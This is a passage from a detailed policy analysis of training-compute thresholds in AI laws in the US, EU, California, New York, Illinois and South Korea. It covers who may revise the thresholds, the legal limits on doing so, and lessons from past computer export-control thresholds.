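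The draft also makes a company responsible if its substantial modification brings a system within the rules. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations and a customer adds 3 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the system met the other conditions and the change counted as substantial, the customer would have to assess risks from the whole life of the model, including training it knew little about. The original developer would have no duties under Article 32. The Alliance wants to limit the customer's responsibility to risks from its own changes. In California, neither company would be a frontier developer, because neither used enough compute itself.

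The threshold may come up for review before the government first applies it. In March 2026, the ministry set up a study group of academics, industry associations and civic organisations to consider improvements to the Act. The Alliance, which takes part, expects the group to discuss whether cumulative compute is still a suitable test and whether the duties should apply to models or to the systems built on them. It asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the group had finished. The Alliance has an interest in delaying the rules, but companies could end up preparing for a test that the government then replaces.

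The table compares the five measures. SB 1047 never became law.

| Law | Compute figure | Other tests | Who may change the figure | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million; separate test for fine-tuned models | Government Operations Agency | Yearly regulations, with approval from the Board of Frontier Models |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 | Foundation model; revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Legislature | New law; Department of Technology recommends changes every year |
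| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | More than 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Legislature | New law; office in the Department of Financial Services reports every year from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 (duties phased in from January 2027) | More than 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Legislature | New law; emergency management agency reports every year from 2029 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree (in force since January 2026) | At least 10^26 | Most advanced technology; broad and serious potential effect on life, safety or rights | President, on a draft from the Ministry of Science and ICT | Amendment to the decree after public comment and cabinet review |

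## 2025 to 2026: US federal policy looks beyond training compute

For more than a year after President Trump revoked Biden's order, the federal government had no compute threshold for reporting. In June 2026 it issued an executive order that relies on secret tests of a model's hacking ability rather than a compute figure. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 would make 10^26 operations a national threshold, add criteria based on how much a developer earns and spends, and override the state laws.

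### Executive Order 14409 and its classified test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026, after models such as Anthropic's Mythos had shown they could carry out cyberattacks. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The final decision belongs to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director. The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

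Biden's order set a public threshold of 10^26 training operations. Under the new order, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could count as a covered frontier model if it was unusually good at hacking. A model trained with 10^27 operations might not count if it was poor at hacking, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Most of the process for covered models is voluntary. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public may therefore have to wait longer. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

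Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The NSA could test a released model without asking the developer, but it would usually need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria for covered models are too narrow.

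The order gives developers no procedure for contesting a determination. It provides for no hearing or appeal, sets no deadline for an answer, and creates no rights enforceable in court (section 5(c)). Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might have to argue against a score it could not fully see. Under the order's text, the company's main remedy is to refuse to cooperate. In the EU, by contrast, a provider can submit benchmark results to rebut the presumption, and the Commission must give reasons if it rejects them.

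The government also reduced what it publishes about model capabilities. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The unit kept testing models internally.

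### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on August 4 that only participating companies would receive the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A company outside the process therefore cannot find out what the government expects of its competitors, or would expect of it if its next model proved good at hacking.

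In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of reviews or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Its list of the records shows that the framework is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is seven pages long and is dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national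 security".

The other records include 28 emails and letters to AI companies specifying which partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials seem to have treated at least one model as covered before they settled the rules. The list does not name any models or give the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has since changed the threshold.

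### The June action against two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order, the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). These were Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department acted under export controls, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic was able to restore both models on July 1, according to Lawfare. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

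Neither company could have predicted this from a published threshold, because none existed, and the NSA's process was still unfinished. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary, after-the-fact licensing and suspected that the administration's long feud with Anthropic had played a part. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the order in effect established compulsory preapproval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the August framework voluntary in name only. The two think tanks usually disagree about regulation, so their agreement here is more significant. Still, the government used export controls, not Executive Order 14409, against Anthropic, so the episode does not prove that it would punish a company for declining the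 NSA's review.

A published compute threshold is far more predictable, because a developer can check its training plan against the number. Under the NSA's test, the developer would have to at least partly train the model before anyone could measure how well it hacks. The developer could run its own hacking tests and ask the government for an early answer, but it could not check that answer against a public standard. With case-by-case action, a developer may not learn that the government objects until customers have started to depend on the model. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reported that such interventions were creating major uncertainty for the industry.

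The less predictable methods can cover models that a 10^26 threshold misses, such as most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Keeping the test secret also has a practical benefit, because a developer that knows the exact test can train its model to score just below the cut-off. But a government could publish who decides, which abilities count and how to appeal without publishing the test questions.

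### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft. The draft's heavier duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

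The new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model much as the state laws do, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It then classifies developers using financial tests, which cover the previous 36 months, include affiliates and are repeated on the first day of each month.

| Developer | Financial test | Main duties, added to those above |
|---|---|---|
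| Frontier | None | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

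The spending figure includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however a company accounts for them. The start-up in the previous section does not face California's fines because its annual revenue is only $40 million. Under the bill, it would become a large frontier developer once it had spent $1 billion, as long as its revenue over three years exceeded $50 million. Even before that, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to publish a model report.

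Two of the bill's definitions could cause trouble. The compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification", but the bill defines a substantial modification as a change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, which has little to do with counting operations. The definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a laboratory owned directly by a large technology company could argue that its parent's money does not count. Both look like drafting errors that Congress could easily correct.

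### A threshold that officials could only raise

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would administer the Act. This official could raise the compute threshold and the dollar amounts through notice-and-comment rulemaking, but could not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

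The bill's criteria can conflict with this limit. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best separates developers whose activities present catastrophic risk from those whose activities do not, taking account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. If a review in 2028 found that models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could help attackers shut down a power grid, the criteria would call for a lower threshold, but only Congress could adopt one.

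The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes an early critic who accepted that the bill would not kill open-source AI but rejected it because "the regulator could move the thresholds". The blogger replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may release any open model, whatever officials later decide. A more direct answer is that the bill only lets the regulator raise the thresholds, so the regulator cannot use them to bring in smaller developers. The more serious worry is that the regulator could raise them too far and exempt too many developers. The regulator could also do little about efficient models. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that this would be only one of the new office's problems, because the office would be unprepared and underpowered.

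The bill would also replace improvised interventions like the one in June with a defined procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines using the same casualty and damage figures as California's SB 53. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way.

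This protection also depends on the compute threshold. If Fable 5 took less than 10^26 operations to train, which Anthropic's disclosure does not rule out, the Secretary could not have used the emergency procedure against it. The government could still have used export controls, and the developer would have had none of the new rights.

### Federal pre-emption and the state laws

Pre-emption means federal law overrides state law. President Trump had already tried to discourage state regulation with Executive Order 14365 of December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it asked for a proposal for national legislation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law on its own, so a lasting national standard needs an act of Congress.

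The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

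The ban on state rules would protect developers of any AI model, but the federal duties replacing those rules would apply only above 10^26 operations. California could no longer lower its threshold to 10^25, for example, and a developer whose largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations would not have to submit catastrophic-risk reports to either the state or the federal government. The bill also does not delay the start of the ban, although large developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal safety framework.

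thezvi objects that states would lose their powers permanently, and that nobody could enforce the Act if the Under Secretary had no interest in doing so. That goes too far, because the US Attorney General could seek penalties, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports. However, the Under Secretary would write the rules for opting in, so an unwilling official could delay the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the pre-emption clause and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. The sponsors answer that companies need one national standard in place of a patchwork.

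The bill, H.R. 9925, was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and does not appear to have advanced by early December. At least one other federal bill uses the same compute threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. It does not appear to have passed either. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it enacts them first.

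### Regulating the company instead of the model

The FRONTIER Act's spending tests reflect a wider argument that the law should target companies rather than models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made this argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in June 2025. They also doubt that training compute is a good guide to danger, and they argue that many risks come from what a company does around its models, such as how it guards its research secrets and uses unreleased models internally. They suggest that a law could instead apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year.

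Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on AI and trains four models with 6 × 10^25 operations each. No model reaches 10^26, so a threshold for individual models set at that level would not cover the company. A spending test would cover it from the start, including its experiments and internal systems. The company could also predict when the duty will apply, since it plans its budget long before it knows how much compute each model will need. Supporters add that small firms gain more certainty. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin argues that tying coverage to large investments lets smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

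The FRONTIER Act only partly adopts this idea. Its financial tests apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26. The company with four smaller models would have no duties under the act, however much it spent.

Spending is also an imperfect sign of danger. At the prices in the first section, renting chips for 10^26 operations costs about $126 million, so a developer could complete several such runs in three years without spending $1 billion. It would have to publish model reports but would not need a safety framework or an auditor. Because the bill requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that spent $5 billion but had no revenue would also stay in the lowest tier.

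Revenue is a particularly late measure because it arrives only after release. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require companies above certain dollar amounts to be able to shut down their models. The blogger thezvi supports the bill but notes that its test is based on a model's past revenue, so every new product is uncovered at first, when it may be most dangerous. He suggests using expected revenue or company-wide revenue instead.

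Dollar amounts need updating as well. As with SB 1047's cost test, cheaper computing would gradually let developers do the same work without meeting the spending test. At the rate Epoch AI gives, computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $300 million in three years. Inflation and growing budgets have the opposite effect, bringing more companies above a fixed amount. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the dollar tests in response to inflation, but only Congress could lower them if capable AI became cheap.

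## Who should be able to change the number: flexibility against legal certainty

The laws described so far let different bodies change a compute threshold, including a cabinet secretary, the European Commission and state legislatures. These choices reflect a debate since 2023 about how to keep the threshold current while letting developers know in advance which rules will apply to them.

### The case for revision and the case for a fixed number

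The main argument for letting officials revise the number is speed. Training methods improve within months, while a legislature may need a year to pass a bill. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on proposals for California, warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. An outdated number can cover firms it shouldn't and miss firms it should cover. The EU's 10^25 still covers models that have fallen far behind the leaders, while the American figure of 10^26 misses most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

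The Center for Data Innovation, which opposed compute thresholds in 2024, wants the definition of a frontier model to change with capabilities and efficiency, so that it covers only the relatively few models that warrant special rules. The Center contrasts the EU, where the Commission can amend the threshold, with California, where SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

The first argument for a fixed number is that developers can plan around it. A large training run lasts for months, and the developer commits money, chips and staff to it well before it begins. If the threshold changes in the meantime, the developer may face duties it did not budget for, or have already missed one that applied before training. Fines make this more serious, because a company should be able to find out what the law requires before the state punishes it for breaking it.

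Opponents of easy revision also worry about how much a law's reach depends on a single number. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 at the end of 2026 would increase the number of models above it from 24 to 77. Raising it to 10^27 would exempt every model whose compute Epoch AI has estimated. An official could therefore greatly expand a law's coverage, or remove almost all of it, without changing the rest of the text. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper on regulating companies instead of models adds that a regulator with the power to choose new criteria may still find it difficult to choose good ones.

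However, a fixed number does not guarantee certainty. The European Commission can change what counts towards 10^25 through its guidelines, and in June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market without any published threshold. Before committing to a training run, a developer needs to know which duties will apply. Officials can change the number often and still meet that need if they announce each change early enough. Early notice matters more when the duties are heavy. A late change might only add a quarterly report, which BIS expected to take about 83 hours, but it could also bring a model under the EU's systemic-risk rules, which can expose the company to fines of 3% of its turnover.

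### One training run under five procedures

Suppose a developer starts a four-month training run on 1 November and plans to use 8 × 10^25 operations. The threshold is 10^26 when the run begins, but falls to 5 × 10^25 on 1 January. By then the run has used about 4 × 10^25 operations and, at the chip price and utilisation in the first section, about $50 million of a $100 million budget. It will pass the new threshold in mid-January. The developer can stop at the threshold and accept a weaker model, or continue and take on the duties that apply above it.

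**Amendment by the legislature.** The governor signed California's SB 53 three months before it took effect. On that timetable, the developer would have had a month after the signature to shrink its training run or prepare for the duties before the run started. An urgent bill passed with a two-thirds majority could take effect at once and remove that month.

A recommendation to the legislature cannot lower the threshold by itself. If the California Department of Technology proposed 5 × 10^25 on 1 January, the threshold would stay at 10^26, and the training run would finish about ten months before an ordinary bill could take effect. The developer would have complete legal certainty, but the state would receive no report on a model that its own experts thought it should examine.

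**Agency rulemaking.** In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency normally publishes the final rule 30 to 60 days before it takes effect, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The whole process can take several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. If the final rule came out on 1 December, the developer would have started its run knowing that the agency had proposed lowering the threshold, but not whether it would do so or by how much. An agency can also skip the comment period or the waiting period for "good cause", as BIS did when it waived the waiting period for its chip export rule in October 2023. If the agency waived the waiting period here, the developer might learn the new number on the day it took effect.

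**EU delegated act.** The EU's actual threshold is already below the size of this run, but suppose it had also started at 10^26. To lower it on 1 January after the usual three months for objections, the Commission would have to adopt the act by the end of September. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot amend it, so the developer would know the exact number a month before starting, but not whether either of them would object. Once the act was in force, the developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission, a deadline that would fall at roughly the time its run passed 5 × 10^25.

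**Indexing.** A law can also change the number by formula. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. A legislature could build that rate into the threshold:

threshold after t months = 10^26 × 2^(−t/9)

If the formula started on 1 April, the threshold would fall to 5.8 × 10^25 by 1 November, low enough for the law to cover the run from its first day, and to 5 × 10^25 by 1 January. The developer could have worked this out as soon as the legislature passed the law. But the formula would keep lowering the threshold even after that stopped making sense. After five years, the threshold would be about 10^24 operations, which cost about $1.2 million at the same chip rental price, and university laboratories might have to report.

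Other indexes change with events instead of the calendar. Suppose the law covered any model trained with at least the compute needed to match a named model from 2024. If researchers published a method on 1 January that halved this amount, the threshold would halve that day, without warning. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by not letting better algorithms lower its threshold.

| Procedure | Speed | Expertise | Notice | Accountability | Exposure to lawsuits |
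|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by the legislature | Often a year or more | Legislators rely on staff and witnesses | Usually months | Elected members vote on the number | Low |
| Recommendation to the legislature | Slowest, since a bill must follow | Specialists advise legislators | Longest | Legislators can ignore the advice | Almost none until a bill passes |
| Agency rulemaking | Months to years; faster with a waiver | Specialist staff and public comments | Proposal, then usually 30 to 60 days | Indirect, through elected leaders | High |
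| EU delegated act | Weeks to six months after adoption | Commission staff and national experts | Exact number known at adoption | Parliament or Council can block it | Moderate |
| Indexing | Automatic | Needed mainly to design the formula | Complete for a schedule, little for an event | Legislators vote once, on the formula | Low for a schedule; higher if officials must estimate the result |

### Legal limits in the United States

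A federal agency can change a threshold only if Congress has given it that power. The non-delegation doctrine requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a scheme that lets a federal agency set how much telecommunications companies must pay into a subsidy fund. A clause like the FRONTIER Act's, which states a purpose and lists criteria, would very probably pass the same test. A law that told an agency only to update a number "as needed" would be easier to challenge.

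Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims authority over a matter of great economic or political significance. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI suggests that an agency's definition of "frontier AI" could plausibly raise a major question in some settings. The risk is probably small for a rule that adds a few companies to a reporting list, and much greater for one that decides who needs a licence to release a model.

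Congress also has to be explicit because of *Loper Bright*, a Supreme Court decision from June 2024. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. They now decide for themselves which reading is best, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. Relying on a power that Congress only implied is therefore riskier. But an agency can still define a term when Congress has expressly told it to, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, and the Court's opinion accepts such delegations. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) goes too far in telling policymakers that, after *Loper Bright*, they can no longer leave such definitions to agencies.

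The institute illustrates the change with a dispute over "small electric motors". Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for them, but did not expressly authorise it to refine the definition. In 2010 the department included motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. A court found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would choose between the two definitions itself.

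The same could happen to an AI law. A draft of California's SB 1047 from May 2024 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Suppose a federal law used those words, and an agency announced that in 2027 they meant 3 × 10^25 operations. Without express authority to set the figure, the agency would have to persuade a court that its estimate was the best reading of the law. Congress could prevent this dispute by granting that authority in one sentence, but it cannot foresee every ambiguity. An agency with the power to change the number, for instance, may not have the power to decide whether generating synthetic data counts as training. The institute expects some agencies to regulate more cautiously to avoid being sued.

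Even with clear authority, an agency must not act arbitrarily. It has to explain its choice with evidence and, if it changes course, consider those who relied on the old rule. The developer in the example could make a good case against an agency that had ignored runs already under way. The Supreme Court also held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that agencies cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress clearly allows it. So without that permission, an agency could require the developer to report in January, but not fine it for failing to report in November. These federal doctrines do not govern state agencies, whose powers depend on state law.

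### Legal limits in the European Union

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets legislators delegate only the power to supplement or amend the "non-essential elements" of a law. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. In a 2012 judgment on the surveillance of sea borders, the EU's Court of Justice held that rules are essential if they require political choices that belong to the legislature.

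An ordinary change to the AI Act's threshold is almost certainly lawful, because legislators named the threshold as something the Commission may amend, but an extreme change might not be. If the threshold were lowered to 10^23 operations, it would match the Commission's rough guide to which models are general-purpose, and nearly all of those models would be presumed to pose systemic risk. That would erase the distinction between ordinary and systemic-risk models, which was one of the main political choices in the Act. A very large increase would do less damage to the law, because models could still be classified as systemic-risk through the capability test or a Commission decision.

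Parliament, the Council or a member state could ask the Court to annul such an act within two months. A company could do so only if the act directly concerned it. Otherwise it would normally have to wait for a decision against it and challenge the threshold then.

EU measures must also respect legal certainty, the principle that rules should make people's duties clear. This principle normally prevents a measure from applying before it is published, but it does not entitle a company to keep the old rules. The Court generally lets a new rule govern the future effects of a situation that began under the old one. When classifying the model, the Commission could therefore probably count the 4 × 10^25 operations from before 1 January, as long as the duties started only on that date.

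The developer might still argue that it needed time to adapt. In *Berlington Hungary* (2015), a case about slot machines, the Court said that a state withdrawing a business's licence must allow a long enough transition or pay reasonable compensation. A duty to evaluate a model is much milder than the loss of a licence, so the argument would be weaker here.

Legal certainty can also support a moving standard. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models but gives no date. Heim and Koessler reason that if legislators had meant the best models of 2024, they would have said so for the sake of legal certainty. On their reading, the category changes as the leading models advance, and the Commission needs to update the compute threshold accordingly.

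### How often the United States changed its computer export threshold

The United States has decades of experience with a technical threshold that officials can revise. The government restricts exports of powerful computers because foreign militaries could use them for tasks such as designing nuclear weapons. Until 2006, the rules measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that in 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed a licence. By 2004, an ordinary new desktop could run at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

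The government raised the threshold repeatedly to keep up with faster computers. From 1996, it sorted countries into tiers, with China, Russia, India and Pakistan in the third. The table shows the speed of the fastest computer that a civilian buyer in those countries could import without a licence.

| Policy announced or in force | Licence threshold for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
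| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Five of these six figures date from a period of two and a half years. Officials could move so quickly partly because export controls count as a foreign-affairs function, which let them skip notice and comment (Federal Register, March 2000). The March rule also renewed a commitment to review the policy every six months and set the next review for April. In October, *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Federal Register, 2000) committed officials to another review by December, and a further increase followed in January. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), the forerunner of BIS, called that increase the president's sixth revision.

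Frequent changes did not make the controls effective. The threshold applied to individual machines, but buyers could link many cheaper ones into a cluster. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the licence threshold was 28,000. Raising the threshold above 70,000 would have made the rule more realistic but not stopped anyone from building a larger cluster. Lowering a training-compute threshold would have a similar weakness if developers could get the same abilities by letting a model compute for longer when it is used.

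Congress tried to ensure that each increase was carefully considered. A law from November 1997 required the president to justify changes for the third tier in a report covering foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. A new threshold for notifying the government of planned exports could take effect only six months after that report. Technology moved faster than this process allowed. In February 2000 the president reported an increase in the notification threshold to 12,500 MTOPS, which took effect on 14 August, and on 30 August he announced a new threshold of 28,000. Congress has since shortened the wait to 60 days.

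The reports were often poor. GAO found the justifications inadequate in 2000, and its *Export Controls* (2001) reached the same conclusion about the increase to 85,000. For the increase to 190,000, the government relied on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be widely available. According to IT World Canada, GAO surveyed ten companies and found only one with such a server. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis. A court might well have found an ordinary regulation arbitrary if it was based on so weak a forecast. The law still had some value, because the reports it required gave GAO more to check.

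Changing the unit of measurement took much longer than changing the number. A government-commissioned Stanford study called MTOPS a poor basis for controls in 1995, and GAO and two other bodies recommended abandoning it in 2000 and 2001. President Clinton supported ending these controls in January 2001 but kept them because the 1997 law required it. The House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law in 2003. MTOPS remained in use until April 2006, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with "weighted teraflops", a measure based on trillions of floating-point operations per second. The president's report on that change also fell short of the law's requirements, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

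Later increases came less often. One came in 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and another followed a December 2015 meeting of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) then raised the threshold from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, which the member states expected to be enough for a few years. They had agreed on the new threshold in December 2021, but it took effect in the United States only in March 2023. International agreement kept American exporters in step with foreign competitors, but it delayed the increase by more than a year.

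Every revision described here raised the threshold, which loosened the rules for exporters and gave them little reason to complain about short notice. AI officials may have to lower their thresholds as methods improve, which would impose new duties. The export record is therefore good evidence that officials can revise a threshold often, but it is little help in predicting how companies or courts would react to frequent cuts.

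### When and how researchers would update a threshold

Heim and Koessler would base updates on risk and use algorithmic progress only to limit how far the threshold can fall. If new methods halve the compute needed for a dangerous ability, they would lower the threshold by at most half, and by less if society has become better at defending itself. They also expect a threshold adopted as a precaution to rise as officials learn which models are safe. They criticise the EU's update clause because it mentions better algorithms and hardware but not better defences or new knowledge about which models are safe.

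The proposal to check the threshold at least every couple of months can be compatible with legal certainty, because a check need not lead to a change. The Commission could publish a short assessment every two months and amend the number once in two years. Developers would see from the assessments that a change was coming.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends setting an interval for reviews, though it says the best interval is unknown. It cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law gave a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". All the agencies said reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, but they were judging their own work, so this finding is less useful than the one about intervals. The article adds that regulators need technical staff and access to company data, or they will have little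 to base a new number on.

The same article suggests that Congress could authorise interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments. That would suit an emergency, but the developer in the example would get no warning. Such rules are better used to raise a threshold, since companies rarely need time to prepare for fewer duties.

Researchers have also considered indexing the threshold so that it adjusts automatically. Heim and Koessler would let officials override the threshold even if it were tied to the size of the largest training run. Others have proposed using "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in methods, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. For example, a law might cover models above 10^26 operations "at 2023 efficiency". If methods had become four times as efficient since then, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations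 would reach that level.

The factor of four is hard to measure. If one laboratory estimated a threefold improvement and another a fivefold one, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^25 by the first estimate and 2 × 10^25 by the second. The model in the example would be covered only under the second estimate. The result also depends on which performance test the law uses, and a developer cannot know its model's score before training. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators not to use effective compute yet, although they think it could one day become a standard measure, like GDP per person.

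### Testing the compromises

Most proposals for allowing revisions while preserving legal certainty restrict when or how officials can change the number. The case of the developer with the four-month run is a useful test of these proposals.

With **fixed review dates**, companies know when to expect a decision. If a new threshold could take effect only on 1 January, a developer could start its training run earlier or budget for the duties, though it still would not know the new number. A review may not lead to a revision, but the six-monthly reviews of computer exports did produce several.

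**Advance notice** solves the developer's problem most directly. With 180 days' notice, officials would have to publish the new figure by 5 July, almost four months before the run began. However, efficient models could stay outside the rules for another half-year, and the new number might be out of date by the time it took effect, as happened in August 2000. Legislators could limit these drawbacks by requiring long notice only for cuts and letting increases take effect at once. The FRONTIER Act instead requires 180 days' notice for an increase and does not let officials make cuts at all.

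An exemption for training runs already under way protects developers even if they get little notice of a new threshold. But a company could abuse it by starting a small run just before the threshold changes and adding to it for a year. Lawmakers could limit the exemption to compute that the developer had already planned and could document. They could also exempt the run only from duties that apply before or during training, so the developer would still have to test the model and report the results before release.

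**A limit on the size of each change** stops an official from drastically changing the law all at once. If the number could no more than halve or double in a year, the cut to 5 × 10^25 would be allowed, but a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 would take four annual steps. That is slow if a new method suddenly makes much smaller models dangerous. The limit also has to apply to the total change over a period, because officials could otherwise make several permitted changes in a row. A yearly limit of a doubling would have blocked the increase in the computer threshold from 28,000 to 85,000, which the government announced less than five months after the previous increase.

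A rebuttable presumption like the EU's reduces the harm from a mistaken classification. It helps least in the middle of a training run, when the developer has only forecasts and early test results to offer as evidence. It also doesn't cover dangerous models below the threshold, so it works better when the threshold is too low than when it is too high.

Under automatic expiry, the threshold or the power to change it lapses unless someone renews it, which is meant to force a decision. If the threshold lapsed during a legislative dispute, developers would have no duties until the dispute ended, and could not tell what duties would follow. The EU avoids this by letting only the Commission's power to change the threshold expire.

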